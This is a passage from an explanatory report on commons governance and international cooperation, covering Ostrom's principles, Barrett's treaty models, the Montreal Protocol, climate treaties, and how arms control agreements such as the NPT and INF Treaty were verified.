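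Some critics think the principles overlook power within the community. A village can let everyone vote on the rules while a few rich families make the real decisions. Cox and colleagues measured success by how well people managed the resource, so a thriving forest from which the poor had been driven out could have counted as a success. Baggio and colleagues' stricter test partly answers this criticism, since it excluded cases with conflict among the users. It may still overlook people who never became users, such as newcomers to Törbel or most farmers outside Valencia's old irrigated area.

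Ostrom's principles may describe groups that would have succeeded anyway, rather than cause their success. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups could make and keep such rules because they were all communities whose members were vulnerable to one another. A comparison of three communities in Maharashtra, India, suggests that having the rules is not enough. All three had rules setting graduated penalties, but only the one that managed its forest well enforced them.

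The laboratory experiments are the best evidence against this doubt, because people who did not depend on each other for a living still did much better once they could talk. But their agreements only had to last as long as the experiment.

Conditions outside a community also affect cooperation. A study of 48 irrigation communities in south India found less cooperation where farmers had closer links to towns and markets. Someone who can earn a wage in town has less to lose if the canal silts up. Cox and colleagues accepted that Ostrom's list was incomplete and concluded that the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

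### Why a global commons is harder

All this evidence comes from communities. Cox and colleagues did not test whether the principles apply to larger systems, but they thought several plausibly could, including fair shares of costs and benefits, participation in rule-making and ways to settle disputes. The political scientist Oran Young was more doubtful.

Ostrom had already considered the problem with four co-authors in *Revisiting the Commons* (Science, 1999). They first noted that more participants make it harder to agree on rules and enforce them, and about six billion people then shared the atmosphere. National governments can negotiate on people's behalf, but they can also hinder a solution.

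Those people also differ from one another much more than villagers do. Differences in culture make it harder to recognise a shared interest, and the gap between rich and poor countries adds a dispute over who should pay. Global resources also affect one another in complicated ways. A country that clears forest to grow crops for fuel may burn less oil but destroy the habitat of many species.

The article's next concern was that population growth, economic development and new technology can change conditions so quickly that a resource passes a threshold before anyone notices, and past experience becomes a poorer guide. The fishers at Alanya spent more than ten years improving their rotation, and that work would have been little use if the fish had disappeared within five years.

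A treaty also binds only the states that accept it, so a government whose participation matters can refuse to join until it gets special privileges. A village, by contrast, can outvote a stubborn herder and fine him if he disobeys.

Finally, there is only one planet to experiment on. People who ruined a local resource could sometimes move elsewhere, and their neighbours could learn from the mistake. If a rule for the whole atmosphere fails, nobody can move away from the damage.

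Some of these obstacles are easier to get around than others. When a problem depends on total effort, a few large countries can make most of the difference, so the number of people involved matters less than it seems to. Trials in individual countries can replace some of the missing experiments. Consent and the time needed to learn are harder to replace.

### Polycentric governance

For climate change, Ostrom proposed polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres at several levels each have some independence. She had studied it in American cities long before she wrote about climate. In her research on policing, small departments often served their neighbourhoods better than large ones, but crime laboratories worked better when they served a wider area. A city could therefore have small police departments that shared a laboratory.

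In her 2009 World Bank paper, *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, Ostrom argued that waiting for a single global treaty was a mistake. Households, companies, cities and national governments make decisions that affect emissions, and many can benefit from acting now. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and a city with fewer cars has cleaner air. These efforts also let governments compare what works, and people who see others doing their part may be more willing to do their own.

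She recognised that this approach has weaknesses. A factory might move from a strict region to a lax one, so emissions fall in the first and rise in the second. Someone might also sell credits for trees that would have grown anyway. She also did not think local action made a global agreement unnecessary.

Critics point out that climate pledges by cities, regions and companies have achieved little on their own. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2018* estimated that if all these pledges were kept, emissions in 2030 would be only 0.2 to 0.7 billion tonnes a year lower than under national pledges alone. Global emissions in 2017 were 53.5 billion tonnes. The effect is small partly because a city's cuts may only help its country meet an existing national target. According to the report, much larger cuts were possible if such initiatives expanded, so its figures are stronger evidence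 that they had delivered little by then than that the approach can't work.

Having many independent centres of decision makes it more likely that one will find a good method, but also that one will fail. The approach therefore suits climate change, which depends on total effort, better than a weakest-link problem such as eradicating polio.

### Stern's revision

The psychologist Paul Stern (2011) considered whether Ostrom's principles scale in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, which covers the risks of emerging technologies as well as natural resources. The two are similar because a technology's developers may keep most of the profit while people around the world share the danger.

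Stern thought Ostrom's principles remained useful but needed revision. In a local commons, the people who overuse the resource usually suffer from it themselves, and they can often see the damage soon enough to change what they do. With a global resource or a new technology, the harm may fall on people who had no part in causing it, and it may take decades to appear or to repair.

His revised principles call for investment in science and for independent monitors who answer to everyone with a stake in the outcome. The people affected should help decide what scientists study and what rules follow from the results. Institutions from the local to the global level should share the work of making and enforcing rules, with higher levels helping lower ones take part. All should plan to change as they learn.

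This list has no counterpart to Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries. A village can refuse to admit another herder, but no one can keep people out of the atmosphere, and people exposed to a dangerous technology may live far from anyone who uses it. Other principles appear in a changed form. Ostrom's monitors were often the users themselves, whereas Stern's need scientific help to find out what is happening. Stern also relied more on higher levels of government, which Ostrom had mainly asked not to interfere.

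Stern's list has less evidence behind it than Ostrom's. Researchers could compare dozens of fisheries and forests to see which rules were associated with success, but they have only one atmosphere to study.

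## Environmental treaties that made cooperation pay

Governments have nonetheless protected one part of that atmosphere, the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they have phased out almost all the chemicals that were thinning it, even though any government could have refused to take part. The climate treaties have achieved much less, in large part because a country loses less by staying out of them.

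### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

A country can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the accused country to appear or to accept a punishment if it loses, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization points out. Since states are also free not to sign, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

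In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) modelled the problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose there are ten countries, and each one that acts lowers its own payoff by 2.5 but raises every country's payoff, including its own, by 1. If *z* countries act, each of them gets *z* − 2.5, and each of the others gets *z*. A country that acts alone loses 1.5. If all ten act, each gains 7.5, but any one of them could get 9 by not acting while the other nine do.

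Barrett assumes that members decide together what is best for them as a group, so they won't carry out a threat that would hurt them. Two members would not act, because each would lose 0.5 by doing so, but three would act and gain 0.5 each. If one of the three left, the other two would stop acting and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0, so all three stay. A fourth country would get 1.5 by joining but gets 3 by staying out, so it doesn't join.

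With ten countries, the stable treaty has three members, and the ten together gain 22.5 out of a possible 75. Larger treaties collapse because the remaining members cannot credibly threaten to punish a country that leaves. If one of ten members left, the other nine would still gain 6.5 each by keeping the treaty, so a country thinking of leaving can expect them to continue.

A higher cost of acting can keep more countries in a treaty. If acting cost 9.5, nine members would lose 0.5 each, so the treaty would end if one of the ten left. All ten would therefore stay, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett found more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can keep some 200 countries fully cooperating only when the total gain from cooperation is small.

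Barrett's model also bears on a dispute about whether treaties need sanctions. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that they mostly don't, because states feel obliged to keep their agreements. George Downs and his co-authors replied that states comply because they mostly sign agreements that require little of them. Barrett showed that even if every state feels obliged to keep its agreements, this doesn't solve the collective-action problem, because no norm obliges a state to sign. In the example, the stable treaty has three members even if all ten countries always keep their word.

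### How a trade penalty creates a tipping point

Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and that each member's restrictions cost each outsider 0.2. If *m* countries are already in, an outsider gets *m* − 0.2*m*. By joining, it would get (*m* + 1) − 2.5. Joining pays when

*m* − 1.5 > 0.8*m*,

which simplifies to *m* > 7.5. An outsider therefore gains by joining once eight countries are in.

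| Countries already in | Join | Stay out, no penalty | Stay out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.2 |

The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Once all ten countries have joined, none wants to leave, because leaving would cut its payoff from 7.5 to 7.2.

Reaching eight members is difficult because a treaty with three is still stable. A fourth country would give up 2.4 to get 1.5 by joining. One solution is to have the treaty take effect only when eight countries have ratified it. A country can then ratify early without the risk of paying 2.5 alongside only two or three others.

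The penalty also has to be large enough. At 0.1 per member, even the tenth country would rather stay out. At 0.5, a country does better by joining once four others have joined. The example also assumes that the penalty doesn't hurt members, whereas real trade restrictions hurt both sides. If they hurt members badly enough, outsiders won't believe the threat. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warned that powerful trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

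### The fur seal treaty of 1911

An early treaty used several of these methods to save the North Pacific fur seal. The seals bred on Russian and American islands but spent much of the year on the high seas, where Canadian and Japanese ships hunted them. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes hunting at sea as inefficient and attributes the seals' near-extinction to its growth. Many of the seals shot at sea sank before hunters could recover them, and many were nursing mothers whose pups then starved. On land, hunters could choose young males that the herd could spare.

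The United States first claimed the legal right to protect seals beyond its own waters. An arbitration tribunal rejected the claim in 1893 but drew up its own rules to preserve the herd. According to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*, those rules had no sound scientific basis, and hunting at sea increased. The rules also didn't bind Japan, so Japanese ships could hunt where Canadian ones could not.

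In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to ban the hunting of fur seals at sea. The United States and Russia each promised Canada and Japan 15 per cent of the skins they took on land, so Canada and Japan would profit from a healthy herd even though they had given up hunting. Members also closed their markets to skins taken at sea. They could not stop ships from other countries from hunting on the high seas, but those ships would have had trouble selling their catch.

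Barrett writes in his slides *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* that the 1911 fur seal treaty "changed the rules of the game". The herd recovered, and the treaty lasted until Japan withdrew in 1941. With only four parties, each could expect the hunt to resume if it left.

### The science and the producers

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were stable and not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability also made them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, causing skin cancer and cataracts.

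The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to cuts. That year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs were the cause.

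DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had long opposed further limits, arguing that the evidence was too weak. It had also cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it supported an international limit. A purely American limit would have let foreign competitors take its customers, while an international one would restrain those competitors too and create a market for substitutes, which cost more than CFCs. In 1988, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Its motives remain in dispute, since it could expect to profit from the substitutes, but it had little reason to develop them until regulation was likely.

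According to an account of the talks from the diplomatic history association ADST, European negotiators wanted to limit only production, and Europe exported about 40 per cent of what it made. A production limit alone would have suited European companies. If a treaty had cut their production from 100 tonnes to 60, they could have stopped exporting and kept their customers at home fully supplied, while other countries bore the whole cut. The final treaty therefore also limited consumption, which the official British text (FCDO, 1990) defines as production plus imports minus exports.

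### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* committed its members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and later halve it. Those cuts were too small to save the ozone layer, but several features of the treaty made it possible to go further.

Under *Article 16* (Ozone Secretariat), the treaty would take effect only when at least eleven members that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. No country had to start cutting while most of the large consumers remained outside. The treaty met this threshold in time to take effect on 1 January 1989.

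**Trade restrictions.** The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gave members one year to ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Members also had to list products containing those chemicals, with a view to banning those imports too. A country that stayed out could still make CFCs, but it would lose export markets for them, and perhaps for its refrigerators too. The bans also gave companies less reason to move their factories to non-member countries.

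**Money for poorer countries.** Developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still refused to join. They used few CFCs at the time and wanted affordable refrigerators for their growing populations. Gallagher recounts that representatives of sixty countries met in London in June 1990 to renegotiate the treaty and created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund was to receive $160 million over three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

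Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up the cuts for a chemical already listed in the treaty by a decision that binds all of them, as the United Nations handbook on the Protocol explains. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London, members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for industrialised countries. Governments could therefore start with modest cuts and go further as substitutes improved, without having to persuade every legislature again.

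### What the treaty has achieved

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the members' meeting in Kigali in November 2026. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because the chemicals last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the treaty's scientific panel, in its 2022 assessment, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

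The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong winds that trapped cold air over Antarctica. At its largest, it covered 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as abundant as in 2000.

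Companies may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, an exemption negotiators allowed because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the chemicals would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), about 3.6 per cent actually escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

Scientists can also check what governments report by measuring the air. In 2018 they announced that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that can escape from chemical plants, also exceed what countries report. At Kigali, members asked for more analysis but could not agree on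 how to run additional monitoring stations.

They also agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, only $360 million of it new money. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the previous budget as a record $965 million and reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated the need at at least $1.23 billion. The members that rely on the fund now have more to do, since they are also phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate.

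### What Kyoto and Paris lacked

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but only for industrialised countries. In its first period, 35 countries agreed to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified it. Canada ratified it but missed its target and withdrew.

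Barrett pointed out in 1998, seven years before Kyoto took effect, that the treaty had no way to deter free riders. Its threshold for taking effect didn't solve this, because a threshold alone creates no tipping point. In the ten-country example without a penalty, a country still does better by staying out when the other nine are in. Kyoto's penalty for members that missed their targets was also weak. They had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, but they could avoid this by leaving or by negotiating an easier target.

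The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach. Each government sets its own target and must report its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. Nearly every country joined. In the model, it is easy to recruit ten members if none has to pay the 2.5. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. Defenders of the agreement hope, as Ostrom did, that visible efforts will encourage others. Cheaper solar and wind power does make action more attractive, but a country whose own benefit exceeds the cost of acting has reason to act with or without a treaty.

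Climate negotiators would have found Montreal's trade restrictions hard to copy. CFCs went into a limited range of products, but producing almost anything emits some greenhouse gases. Banning everything outsiders made with fossil fuels would amount to a trade embargo, which would also be very costly for the countries imposing it.

Barrett's alternative was to divide the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases and sectors. Members of the Montreal Protocol did something like this for HFCs with the 2016 Kigali Amendment. By September 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, and the WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. From 2033, its parties will stop trading HFCs with countries that haven't joined it.

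### Was ozone an easy problem?

Sceptics argue that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because the problem was unusually easy. A few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the benefits far exceeded the costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. Most of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future, so the estimate depends heavily on how the agency valued those lives. But the estimated benefits were more than 60 times the cost, so even a much lower estimate would have justified acting alone.

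If that is right, the United States resembled the herder in Olson's theory who gains enough from a watchman to pay the whole wage, and it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. This also explains how a treaty with large benefits could attract nearly every country, even though Barrett found that full cooperation lasts only when the gains are small. His basic model assumes that all countries are alike and that none gains by acting alone.

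However, the same agency put the American benefits at about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in, so acting alone would have secured less than 40 per cent of them. Poorer countries had much less reason to act, and their use of CFCs was likely to grow. They joined in large numbers after the trade restrictions and the Multilateral Fund were in place. It is hard to tell which mattered more, because both took effect at about the same time. But China and India stayed out until the fund existed, which suggests that good science and American leadership weren't enough.

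The treaty also made the problem easier. DuPont had neglected substitutes when it saw no market for them, but the prospect of international limits gave it and its competitors a reason to invest in them. The availability of substitutes, which in hindsight looks like a lucky feature of the ozone problem, was therefore partly a result of regulation.

Barrett thought both the treaty's design and the underlying payoffs mattered. He wrote that even skilled negotiators in Kyoto could match Montreal's success only if the payoffs were favourable. The sceptics are probably right about why rich countries were willing to act, but they explain less well why nearly every other country followed.

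### Conditions for success

Both successful treaties covered a narrow activity that a few parties dominated. The four sealing countries could reach an agreement among themselves, and the largest consumers of CFCs could bring the Montreal Protocol into force without waiting for other countries.

Outsiders also stood to lose trade with the members. A closed market deters a country that wants to sell seal skins or refrigerators there, but not one that trades little with the members or can sell elsewhere. Export controls on AI chips would likewise not deter countries that could make their own. Trade penalties may also have little effect on a state that thinks its survival is at stake, which is one reason limits on weapons are harder to enforce this way.

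Countries that would have lost by cooperating received a share of the seal skins or money for new equipment in return, so other parties had to gain enough from the agreement to compensate them. Producers also had alternatives, since sealing could continue on land and DuPont could sell other refrigerants. A treaty that requires an industry to give up its main product with nothing to replace it would probably meet much more resistance.

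Finally, the damage was slow enough for governments to correct their early mistakes. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty, and its first limits were too weak. Governments could tighten them because the ozone layer was still mostly intact and can recover, though recovery over the Antarctic will take until the 2060s or later.

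## Arms agreements between rivals, and how they were checked

A state's security depends on how strong it is compared with its rivals, whereas a country loses nothing if its neighbour also has a healthy ozone layer. Two states that cut their forces equally can save money and be no less safe, so they have reason to agree. But each would gain more if only the other disarmed, and a state that cheats successfully may become too strong for its victim to punish.

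Checking is also harder for states than for herders. A herder gives nothing away by letting his neighbours count his cows, but a state that lets a rival's inspectors into an air base may show them where it stores fuel and how few of its aircraft can fly.

### Transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the secrets inspectors might learn are the main obstacle to arms agreements. Fear of cheating alone can't explain why agreements are rare, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect. Their transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating reliably enough to deter it. Their security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or building up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

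The figures below are invented, but the cases resemble real ones. Suppose an agreement is worth 20 to each state, relative to having no agreement. A state that cheats gets 100 if it escapes detection, and loses the agreement and gets 0 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 100(1 − *p*) on average, so keeping the agreement is worth more only when *p* is above 0.8. The inspecting state will keep the agreement only if exploiting the secrets it learns through inspection would bring it less than 20.

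| What the agreement limits, and how | Chance of catching a cheat | Gain from exploiting secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, watched from outside | 90% | 0 | Both sides comply |
| Aircraft, watched from outside | 40% | 0 | Cheating pays |
| Aircraft, with inspectors free to go anywhere | 95% | 35 | Exploiting the secrets pays |
| Missiles, with a sensor at one factory gate | 85% | 5 | Both sides comply |

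Inspectors with free access would catch almost anyone who built forbidden aircraft, but a state won't allow the visits if it expects its rival to exploit them. There may be no level of access that is enough to catch violations and that the inspected state would still accept.

The required chance of detection depends on how much a state would gain from undetected cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a rival that has a hundred of its own. If undetected cheating were worth 40 instead of 100, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough. Cheating is also harder to detect when it takes less time. If monitors have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a secret project each month, they have an 87.5 per cent chance of noticing one that takes three months, but only a 50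 per cent chance if it takes one.

In their model, if inspection gave nothing away, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest example. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have exposed his security arrangements. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

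Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the 2003 war would have been avoided. That is probably too strong, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and the United States had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. They also note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty because the monitoring that would satisfy them is too revealing for the other side to accept.

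### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority take over the world's dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines onwards. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up only after the system of control was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the details of inspection afterwards.

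Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, with no guarantee that the United States would give them up. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly without being able to tell whether anyone else was building a bomb. Even if both sides had kept their word, American scientists would still have known how to make one.

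In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports two explanations of the failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. A better sequence might not have been enough, because Stalin had already ordered a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1949. Later agreements between the superpowers reduced the sequencing problem by having both sides disarm in stages.

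### Limits that needed no inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the number and size of battleships and other large warships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty had no inspectors, but shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. Spies might miss a ship that was slightly too heavy, but a small excess would not change the balance of power.

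The same governments could not agree on limits for armies and aircraft. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states that want to restrict the military uses don't want to lose the civilian ones.

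Inspectors could have told the difference, as the Allies had shown in Germany after the First World War. France insisted on inspection, but Britain refused. Britain's stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

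The naval limits held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while governments kept building other weapons. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower limit, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. Inspectors would not have prevented this, since Japan withdrew openly.

The test ban of 1963 also covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years about a ban on all nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but instruments then could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered two or three, because it regarded more as a cover for spying. When relations improved after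 the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground.

The ban sharply reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. France and China did not join, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

Better technology later widened the range of weapons that states could limit without inspectors. Talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union set limits in the 1972 SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then made it possible to count missile silos. Soviet forces had also roughly caught up with American ones, so the satellites were probably not the only reason.

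### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in 1968, divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons, though they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. They were also promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

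Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because these are easier to monitor than the work of turning them into a bomb. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, few, and slow to produce enough material for a weapon. Designing and testing the other parts takes less space, is easy to disguise as work on ordinary explosives, and may happen on military bases that no state wants to open to inspectors.

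The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA. The agency defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. It also estimates the *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
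|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds, such as oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. A state would need 1,875 kg of reactor fuel that is 4 per cent uranium-235 to get 75 kg of uranium-235, and it would still have to enrich the fuel further before using it in a weapon. Inspectors can therefore check this fuel less often than plutonium.

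The agency decides how often to inspect partly by how long the material takes to convert into weapon parts. If a state removes plutonium oxide the day after a visit and inspectors return a year later, the weapon parts may have been ready for 11 months. Even monthly visits could be too late for material that takes one to three weeks to convert, so the agency also uses cameras, seals and short-notice inspections.

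The estimates are deliberately cautious. They assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. But detection has to come early enough for other governments to respond, and a few weeks is not long for them to agree on what the evidence means and what to do about it.

A state could also take the material gradually, removing 8 kg of plutonium over a year at less than 700 grams a month. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 0.1 per cent is enough to hide the whole amount. The IAEA accepts that it can't give absolute assurance. It aims to deter states by making early detection likely enough that they won't take the risk.

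These checks do little good if a state builds a secret plant. Iraq belonged to the treaty but concealed much of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War. After discovering undeclared activities in several countries, the agency designed stronger inspections. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement under which states provide more information and access, but states have to accept this agreement separately.

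The five recognised nuclear powers face much lighter checks. Each offers the IAEA a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, India, Israel and Pakistan accept inspection only of particular items. All three have nuclear weapons, and none has joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

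President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason the number is this low, because many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but created no inspectorate. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing.

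The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

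Inspection would have been difficult, because the equipment for growing anthrax can also be used to make vaccines, and a small stock of bacteria can quickly become a large one. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of its defence laboratories and drug companies at risk. The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is especially severe here. The Biological Weapons Convention may still have discouraged countries that had little interest in such weapons, but it did not stop the largest programme in the world.

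### A sensor at the factory gate

Inspection worked for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Satellites could not reliably count these missiles because their launchers could move at night.

In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit American plants and study stealth technology and radar. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

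In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether each missile leaving was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors also had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that the two looked identical from the outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons the warheads gave off.

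American officials knew that the Soviet Union might still hide some violations, but they thought the system would catch enough. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mostly hiding bureaucratic waste and incompetence. The change of leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev probably helped. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change can lead rivals who expect deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

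The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 1991, and inspections ended as planned in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019, citing the alleged breach and the treaty's lack of limits on China. The alleged breach came after inspections had ended, but inspectors might not have found a new missile outside the particular sites they monitored.

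### The end of New START

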